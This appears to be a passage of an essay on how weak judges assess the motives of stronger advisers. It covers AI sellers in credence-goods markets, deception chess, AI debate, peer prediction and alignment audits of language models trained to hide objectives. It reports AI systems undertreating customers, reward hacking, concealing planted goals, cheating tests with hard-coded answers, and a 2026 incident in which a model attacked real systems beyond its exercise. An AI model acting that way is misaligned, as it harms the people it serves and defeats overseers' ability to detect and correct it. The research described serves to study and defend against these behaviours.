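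The price is a small clue, because experts charged an average of 70 points for problems they really believed were severe, 6 more than when they were lying. This difference narrowed in later rounds as experts learned what customers would accept. Customers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model can compare margins in advance, but customers here couldn't, because the experts set their prices after the diagnosis.

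The participants were students who had no patients and would never meet their customers again, so two-thirds is a poor estimate of how often real doctors lie. The study is still useful because it shows that mistakes and lies can look identical to the customer, even when researchers can count each exactly from their record of what the expert saw before giving the advice.

### Language models as sellers

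In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), the expert is an AI system whose instructions the researcher can vary. The experiments used the same treatment costs as the example above, 2 and 6. Each market had four sellers and four customers, who met only once. The AI sellers were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024 and that is far less capable than the best models of 2026.

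When human customers faced human sellers with neither liability nor verifiability, 66% of them chose to buy. Although the sellers were anonymous and had a strong financial reason to cheat, only about 30% intended to cheat any of their four customers. When the sellers were copies of Claude told to maximise their own earnings, only 44% to 50% of customers bought. The model always provided the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, so the customers were right to be wary. With liability, customers bought about equally often from people and from the model.

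The most revealing case was a market with verifiability. Erlei gave some copies of the model 300 records of trades between people, and these copies set prices of 4 and 8. Both treatments then had a margin of 2, so the model had no financial reason to cheat. Customers seem to have recognised this, since 67% bought, about the same share as bought from human sellers. But the model still gave everyone the cheap treatment. A customer who expected honesty at those prices would have expected to gain 4 on average. The actual average was 1, less than the 1.6 from not buying.

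The customers had read the prices correctly but still misjudged the seller. An instruction to maximise earnings doesn't determine what to do when both treatments pay the same. The theory assumes that sellers with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. That is roughly true of most people, and the customers apparently expected it of the model too, but it was not true of this model.

In another experiment, human sellers could let Claude set their prices and choose the treatments. Every seller made this decision under two conditions. In one, Claude was always instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. In the other, sellers who delegated could choose its objective, such as maximising the seller's and customer's combined earnings or considering only fairness between them. Most sellers delegated under both conditions, and a small majority of those who delegated under the second chose an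 objective that took the customer into account.

A total of 610 customers then decided whether to buy. Some could see each model's objective and others couldn't. In markets without liability or verifiability, disclosure had opposite effects depending on whether sellers had a choice:

| What the AI sellers could pursue | Customers who bought when the objective was hidden | When it was visible |
|---|---|---|
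| Only the seller's earnings | 70% | 56% |
| An objective chosen by the human seller | 66% | 80% |

When sellers could choose, disclosure also changed which seller customers went to. The share who picked a model working only for the seller fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one maximising combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The market reached 74% of its maximum income, compared with about 52% when the objectives were hidden. With liability, disclosure was largely unnecessary and the differences in efficiency were no longer significant.

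This is the strongest evidence here that customers who know an expert's goal can do well without checking its work. But the experiment guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the real one, so customers didn't have to infer it or wonder whether the disclosure was true. A real seller might disclose one goal and give the model another. In the experiment's markets without protection, sellers earned the most when the model worked only for them and customers didn't know it, so they would have had a reason to hide the model's goal.

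The disclosed objective was also only an instruction, which the model didn't always follow as a customer might hope. In simulations with AI customers and verifiability, models instructed to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the customers with serious problems. In simulations with liability, models maximising combined earnings overcharged customers 92% of the time. This was consistent with their objective, because overcharging moves money from the customer to the seller without changing the total. A customer who knows a model's objective therefore still has to work out what it permits.

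### Markets with AI on both sides

AI agents may also act for the customers. In Erlei's simulations, where Claude played both roles, every AI customer bought from an AI seller when the seller was liable, and none did otherwise. Erlei and Meub repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and again found that liability led every customer to buy.

With verifiability but no liability, the GPT-5.1 customers did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sellers told to maximise their earnings set average prices of 5 and 9, which give equal margins, and no customer bought from them. Sellers with no stated objective set average prices of 4 and 7, which make undertreatment more profitable, and every customer bought. The customers seem to have responded to the lower prices and ignored the margins.

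Customers were sensible to refuse prices of 5 and 9, because the sellers who set them planned to cheat despite the equal margins. Accepting 4 and 7 was a mistake, because a customer who always gets the cheap treatment for 4 gains only 1 on average and would do better not to buy.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, and experience didn't solve the problem. In markets without liability or verifiability, prices fell in the early rounds and nearly all customers started buying. But sellers with no stated objective, or with instructions to maximise their own earnings, continued to undertreat almost everyone, and customers kept returning to them as long as prices were low enough.

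Letting customers recognise individual sellers had inconsistent effects. When sellers were maximising their own earnings, the four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise the sellers and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by never buying anything. When sellers had no stated objective, the customers earned $184 with recognition and $103 without it.

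Instructions about the sellers' goals had a much larger effect. Sellers told to be fair or to maximise combined earnings rarely undertreated anyone. But those maximising combined earnings often charged less than their treatments cost and lost money, which a real business could not do for long.

Erlei and Meub report that these AI markets were often more efficient than the human ones, but the efficiency scores aren't directly comparable. Human sellers in the 2011 experiment earned 1.6 in any round without customers, while the AI sellers earned nothing. A trade therefore added more to an AI seller's income than to a human seller's, which raised the AI markets' scores.

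### How far the comparison extends to AI

People who use an AI system for medical, legal or technical advice are often in the same position as the car owner. They can't check the work, they don't know what the system is trying to achieve, and a good result may not show whether the advice was in their interest. The studies of human experts suggest that they should look at what the adviser, or the company behind it, gains from each recommendation, and be cautious about treating satisfied customers as evidence of honesty.

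The safeguards may be harder to apply to AI systems. Liability works on a mechanic because a court can make the mechanic pay. It also gives an AI company a reason to improve its system, but protecting the company's money may not be one of the system's own goals, and the company can only correct faults it can find.

A mechanic's reputation is informative partly because the same person will do the next repair. A company can replace an AI model or change its instructions overnight, so a good record may belong to a system that customers are no longer using. But one model may advise millions of people, and patterns that no single customer could notice may be obvious in their combined records.

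Customers also know a lot about human experts before meeting them. They can assume that a mechanic wants money, and that many mechanics would feel guilty about cheating. In one laboratory experiment, sellers who had made a promise to a customer cheated less, even though nothing forced them to keep it. Claude undertreated customers when margins were equal, which shows how such expectations can fail with an AI seller. If an AI adviser's final goal had nothing to do with money, its users would learn nothing about that goal by comparing margins, however carefully they did so.

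An AI adviser should be easier to test than a dentist in at least one respect, because researchers could give the same model thousands of records from healthy patients and vary only who pays for the treatment. But an AI adviser might recognise the test, whereas the Swiss dentists had no reason to suspect that their patient was part of an experiment. If it did, honest advice would be weak evidence about its goal, just as returning leftover money was weak evidence about the goal of the agent that did so because someone was watching.

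## Weak judges choosing between stronger advisers

A patient who gets a second opinion may have two dentists who disagree and no way to check either. The disagreement could still help, because each dentist has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and the patient may find a mistake easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* when a novice can reasonably believe one expert over another. His novice has no chance of becoming an expert in time and doesn't trust their own opinions on the subject. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

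Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists the five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice can use:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- how people who are qualified to assess experts rate each one
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Most of this evidence concerns whether an expert is likely to be right. Only evidence about the expert's interests and biases bears mainly on motive. A car owner uses this kind of evidence when comparing a mechanic's profit margins.

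Levy thinks the list is sensible but that novices can't apply it without the expertise they lack. A well-prepared speaker for an industry can out-argue a real expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached their views independently, but scientists constantly rely on each other, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell reasonable reliance from copying. (Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about independence isn't true in general, though he agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.) Levy concludes that people mostly use such evidence to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so it works only for those who trusted the right sources to begin with.

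### Two games of deception chess

In late 2023, members of an online forum tested the problem using chess. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent and could consult three better players by text chat. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, very roughly 800–900 on the US rating scale | Max, new to chess |
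| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 on the same scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com, probably an overestimate |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Whom the player thought honest | One of the liars (70% sure) | The honest adviser (90% sure, after a hint) |

In the first game, the liars began by suggesting good moves to gain Alex's trust. One later got him to push a pawn too far, his first big mistake. Then the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was bad. The other liar argued that this was probably a plot to trap his queen, and Alex listened to the liar, who accidentally talked him into the best move. When the honest adviser later suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, everyone was suspicious and Alex played something else. He won anyway, partly because the computer made mistakes too, and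 still thought the liar who had warned him about the queen was probably the honest one.

In the second game, Max could not follow lines of play more than a move or two long, so the advisers had to argue in general terms, which made it hard for the honest one to justify his suggestions. At the decisive moment, a liar told Max to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook. White captured his queen on the next move and later gave checkmate. Afterwards Max was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, but he had thought there was only one liar. When the organiser told him there were two, he correctly identified the other.

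Getting good results from advisers and recognising their motives are separate skills. Alex won while trusting the wrong person, and Max lost even though he could work out afterwards who had meant well.

Liars who mostly give good advice are hard to detect. Suppose an honest adviser suggests good moves 95% of the time and a liar 90%, and the player can tell afterwards which moves were good. If one in three advisers is honest, the player starts by giving each adviser a 33% chance of being honest. Ten good moves from one adviser raise that to only 46%, and a single bad move then cuts it to 30%. An honest adviser who makes one mistake, as Alex's did, can therefore lose all the trust gained from ten good moves.

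Two games are very little evidence, and the organiser never arranged a third. The skill gap in the first was smaller than the organiser wanted. In the second, Max was short of time and confused about chess notation, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers suggested. One reader argued that this confusion belonged in the experiment, because people who rely on AI advice for hard technical problems will also misunderstand things, and a good adviser should prevent it. Another replied that a player who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. A game with three honest advisers would have helped settle the disagreement.

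### Chess oracles

The advisers in these games were ordinary club players. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, had already proposed using programs, which they call oracles, that are far better at chess than the person they advise. An oracle's goal is either to help the player win (friendly) or to make the player lose (harmful). The player is given one at random and knows the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind it is. Always ignoring the oracle would be better for the player than always obeying it.

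The researchers would first train programs to fill every role, including the player's, and bring in people later. To see whether advice made a difference, they would have the player choose a move before hearing from the oracle, then either keep that move or switch to the oracle's. They could also measure how high the chance of a friendly oracle has to be before the player stops ignoring its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for people advised by powerful AI than a threshold of 20%.

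Sometimes a player should listen even to an oracle that is probably harmful. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which, the player should follow any oracle with more than a 10% chance of being friendly. A player in a nearly lost position is in a similar situation. Miller and colleagues want to exclude such cases because the player would be gambling rather than evaluating the advice.

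A harmful oracle would need moves that look good to a person and turn out badly later, so it would have to understand how people see chess as well as how to play it. It would also have to give some good advice to be believed, but too much could leave the player able to win without further help. The friendly oracle can't say anything that the harmful one couldn't also say, so it may have to avoid strong moves that look strange. After the first deception game, the honest adviser wondered whether it would have been better not to mention good moves that looked suspicious.

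Miller and colleagues also suggest giving the player both kinds of oracle at once and letting them debate. There are reasons to expect that the player would find it harder to tell the two apart as both became stronger. Max's advisers were much further above him in strength than Alex's were above Alex, and had to fall back on general principles, which a liar can quote as easily as an honest adviser. A weak player may also side with the weaker of two advisers, because its suggestions are closer to what the player would have chosen.

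Game results don't have this problem in the same way. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 300 points above another should score about 85% against them, whether their ratings are 1500 and 1800 or 3000 and 3300. A beginner can count those wins. But the count identifies the better player only if both are trying to win, and it doesn't help the beginner decide whether to accept a single piece of advice now. The two deception games can't settle this, because the player, the opponent and the advisers all differed.

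### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would make arguing for the truth the better strategy. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many experiments, the adviser's answer is wrong half the time.

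The results from 2024 were mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped both human judges and weaker language models find the right answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak models judging strong ones on tasks such as mathematics and coding. When there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiments may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

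*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works if nothing is hidden. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

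It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the stronger model. So a judge can benefit even if it is far worse at the task, as long as it can check a specific objection. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also cite work from 2025 on four kinds of contest, including debate, between an overseer and a stronger system. In all four, the overseer's success rate fell as the system grew stronger.

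A judge must also stay accurate when a system learns to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its true accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more reward the lower the judge rated the solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward depended on the correct answers.

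This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, before and after hearing from one or two AI advisers. Debate between two advisers raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

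The single adviser reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptics became more accurate with either method, and debate's advantage among them was not statistically significant. A single adviser could be very persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When it argued against someone's wrong answer, 75% of people ended up right, but when it argued against a correct answer, about half ended up wrong.

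In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but guessing again would have brought people to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

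Language models were less consistent judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, corrected some of its errors. The models may already have known most of the facts and so had little to learn from the debates. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

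An adviser's reputation can also bias a judge. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that most of the answers were correct, and 75% were. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, people had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Half the participants also had a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list didn't help.

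### Right answers and good intentions

These experiments measure how often judges pick the correct answer, not whether they can identify an adviser who means well. In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides were copies of the same model with the same instruction to argue for an assigned answer, so the copy that defended the truth had no better intentions than the other. Even a judge who was right every time would have learned nothing about any difference in the debaters' goals.

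Debate is partly meant to let a judge use the arguments without knowing the debaters' motives. But a judge who concludes that one debater is telling the truth can't assume it will do so on the next question. If the researchers swapped the two sides, the copy that had just told the truth would argue for a falsehood.

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding what is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on the errors. They scored models separately on recognising that a solution was flawed and on finding the flaw. Some of the test arguments correctly call a computer program faulty but blame the wrong part. A judge who is right for the wrong reason may do worse on harder problems, and has poor grounds for calling the adviser dishonest. To infer a motive from an error, the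 judge would need to know what the error was and whether the adviser was likely to have noticed it.

### Ranking advisers by how well they predict each other

A judge who can't follow the arguments could compare how well the advisers predict each other. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this idea, called peer prediction, to language models. Someone who knows more can often guess a less informed person's answers, including their mistakes, but the less informed person can't do the reverse. This asymmetry resembles Vinge's principle that a weaker player can't foresee all of a stronger player's moves.

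Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say 3, the ratio of the two radii, but the answer is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds one more turn. Suppose Alice and Bob each give an answer and predict the other's:

| | Own answer | Prediction of the other's answer |
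|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | Bob will say 3 |
| Bob | 3 | Alice will say 3 |

Alice predicted Bob correctly and Bob failed to predict Alice, so a layperson ranks Alice higher. The layperson doesn't need to know anything about circles. If both had predicted correctly, or neither had, the rule would not have ranked one above the other.

The rule assumes that Alice and Bob answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and draw the best possible conclusions from what they know. If Alice had an eccentric theory and answered 7, she could still predict that Bob would say 3, and he would fail to predict her answer. The rule would then rank her higher even though she was further from the truth. Stronger players are also not always better predictors, as the comparison of Stockfish with Maia showed.

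Above all, this simple rule measures skill rather than motive, so a liar in deception chess could do very well on it. To find a bad move that sounds plausible, the liar has to know roughly what an honest adviser would recommend, while the honest adviser can't easily guess which bad move the liar will choose. Alice could also cheat by predicting Bob honestly but giving a random answer herself, which nobody could predict.

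Qiu and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the advisers only answer the question. A third model estimates how likely Bob's answer is before and after seeing Alice's answer. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If her answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, she scores 0.69. If it leaves the estimate unchanged, she scores 0. If it misleads the third model into lowering the estimate to 10%, she scores −0.69.

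This version did separate honest models from models the researchers told to deceive. It also worked better when the third model was much weaker than the models it scored, including when they were more than 100 times its size. By contrast, a small model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. In another test, the researchers trained a model on deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer high-scoring ones. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the third model had about a sixtieth as many parameters.

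The scores can therefore expose deceptive answers, but not why a model answers as it does. A model that told the truth for now to gain trust would score as well as one that meant to help. The theory also shows only that a model gains nothing by lying when the others are honest. Three of the four models that supplied answers in the retraining experiment were honest, but two of the three advisers in deception chess were lying. If those two had agreed on the same bad move, each one's answer would have made the other's easier to predict.

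## Investigating language models trained to hide an objective

Someone who suspects that a language model has a hidden goal can question it, test it in situations they design, search its training data and examine its internal activity. An alignment audit uses methods like these to find out whether a model has objectives that its developers don't want.

Researchers test audits by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to identify it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can check the auditors' answers.

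### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a planted objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The planted objective was to get higher scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

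Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, outline the original training, which they repeated with a public model:

1. The model learned from documents, written for the experiment, that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models.
2. It learned from example answers that exploited these flaws.
3. It then earned rewards for exploiting the flaws and for hiding its objective.

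The finished model had some odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Hiding these habits and its objective helped the model pursue that objective because, according to the documents, reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

The researchers left five of the flaws out of the later stages of training. In the replication, the model also came to exploit these five more often, although it had only read about them. This suggests it had learned a general objective as well as a collection of habits.

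Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Since only one team had such limited access, the game can't show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck.

The successful teams used three kinds of evidence, one of which was the training data. The documents from the first stage described the supposed flaws in plain English, so an auditor could find them by searching for the right words. The model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, could suggest which words to try.

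Behavioural tests could also produce clues. The model had learned to hide its objective when it replied as an assistant, but auditors could instead have it write the user's next message or complete a passage that described the assistant in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the original study, 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person passages revealed something about the flaws. Even 1.2% can be enough, because an auditor can try many times. If the samples are independent, 100 user messages have a 70% chance of including at least one revealing message, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

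The third kind of evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature might represent by reading the passages that activate it. As with the concepts extracted from AlphaZero, they don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in their version of the model that was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. These habits seem unrelated, but the shared feature suggests they had a common cause. It was also active on the documents about reward models, so it could lead an auditor from the habits to the explanation. But the researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature, and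 in the original public model it responded mainly to scientific and technical text. They say they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

The replication also shows why an auditor who can only talk to a model may fail. Once trained to conceal its objective, the new model almost never revealed it, even to an automated questioner that already knew it. Asking the model to write the user's messages or to complete third-person passages no longer worked either.

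### 56 models and an AI investigator

A team of people can play an auditing game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat the audit. Their 56 models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour, and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

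Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. An auditor who finds such a habit can predict what the model will do but may not have learned its goals.

To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, models trained on descriptions confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations confessed in response to about 9%. The stronger kind of concealment training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

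The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most versions of the experiment it had one additional tool. At the end it could make up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
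|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. The helper model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts, then gave the investigator the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

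A tool that has the model write the user's messages can help expose hidden behaviour. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator that never mentioned Anthropic would see nothing unusual. But when these models wrote the user's messages, they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because their training had included such people. The investigator could then compare how the model treated users from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while chat alone rarely revealed it.

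How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on descriptions of the behaviour with the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. Text completion with a helper found more than 80% of the behaviours planted by description, probably because it prompted the models to reproduce documents like those they had learned from. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the investigator less successful.

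White-box tools, which examine or alter a model's internal activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Several of these tools examined activity on only 50 general prompts, so they may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

White-box tools did help in some cases. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed that features related to regulation were active, it succeeded in eight runs. With a program that describes a model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. But two of the black-box tools with helpers did slightly better, with 15 each.

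### Good tools in an agent's hands

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator find the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for this.

The investigator often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. When it could supply the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper solved this problem by trying many prompts automatically.

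Some tools also led the investigator away from methods that were already working. When it had summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often. Petri's standard tests mostly look for sabotage, and the investigator spent many of its questions checking for things like self-preservation, which it otherwise rarely considered. It identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37.

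Finally, the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed that features related to programming competitions were active, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

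### Were the auditors weaker than the models?

The auditors in these experiments lacked information, but they had little trouble understanding what the models did, such as adding chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it. The people in the 2025 game didn't know how the model had been trained, and three teams succeeded after gaining access to some of that information. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older and generally less capable model. Haiku's only disadvantage was not knowing what those versions had been trained to hide.

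A model more capable than its auditor might also do something harmful that looked like competent work, or produce work whose quality the auditor couldn't judge. Audits for deliberate underperformance come closer to this situation, because an auditor needs some idea of what a model could have done to recognise that it is holding back. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify such models.

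Even so, the auditing methods could help a weaker observer. Someone who can't judge a strong model's plan for a power station may still be able to search the model's training data and find a document that explains an odd preference in the plan.

But the search may be easier when someone has planted the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might leave more scattered traces, and there might be no documents that describe it. Such documents seem to matter, because objectives were much easier to uncover in models trained on descriptions than in models trained on demonstrations.

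A planted objective could also be harder to find than an accidental one, because the researchers trained these models specifically to resist questioning. A model that picked up a bad goal by accident might reveal it to anyone who asked. Nobody knows which planting method best represents the goals of future models, so we can't use the success rates to estimate how often an audit would find a goal that nobody had planted.

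The 2025 model exploited flaws during ordinary conversations, and each time gave the auditors another clue. Benson-Tilsen's ambitious agent might give auditors no odd habits to start from, because it behaves almost like a harmless one until late in its plan.

### Objectives that aren't there

An audit can also report an objective that the model doesn't have. AuditBench doesn't measure how often this happens, because all 56 models had something to find and wrong guesses carried no penalty. An investigator that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones scored as well as one that made only the correct guess.

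Some tools seem likely to produce frequent false alarms. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads. The public model the researchers started from may also have had undesirable behaviours of its own. An auditor who correctly reported one of these would still be marked wrong under the rules of the game.

An audit's success rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit identifies it 60% of the time but also reports an objective in 20% of the models that have none. Among 1,000 models, the audit would make 60 correct reports and 180 false ones, so only a quarter of its reports would be right. If the audit reported no objective in a model, the chance that the model had one would fall from 10% to about 5%.

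*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that reads a model's answers to a series of questions and looks for the same specific behaviour in several of them. The auditor is allowed to conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour, but it is also instructed to be decisive and choose the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak. That may help it find more hidden behaviours, but it could also encourage false accusations.

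### A case where nobody planted the answer

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library and used login details leaked by a security company that had installed it.

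At least two explanations fit what Mythos 5 did. It might have believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise, or it might have been willing to attack real systems to complete its task. As with the walker's left turn, different combinations of goals and beliefs could explain the same action.

In July, Anthropic thought the most likely explanation was that the model mistakenly believed the internet was a simulation, because its written reasoning repeatedly called it one. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have inferred the model's beliefs solely from its statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to continue with a task even when this could cause harm.

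To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of each action, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. It therefore seems to have been able to interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so while pursuing the task.

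The investigators also returned to key moments in the record, changed the evidence and let the model continue. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. If the model had only been making an honest mistake, the new evidence should have reduced those actions more.

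An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is evidence that the model did not want to cause harm for its own sake. It apparently cared enough about whether its actions were real or simulated to stop when it had no doubt, but not enough to check when it was unsure.

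### Different motives for similar attacks

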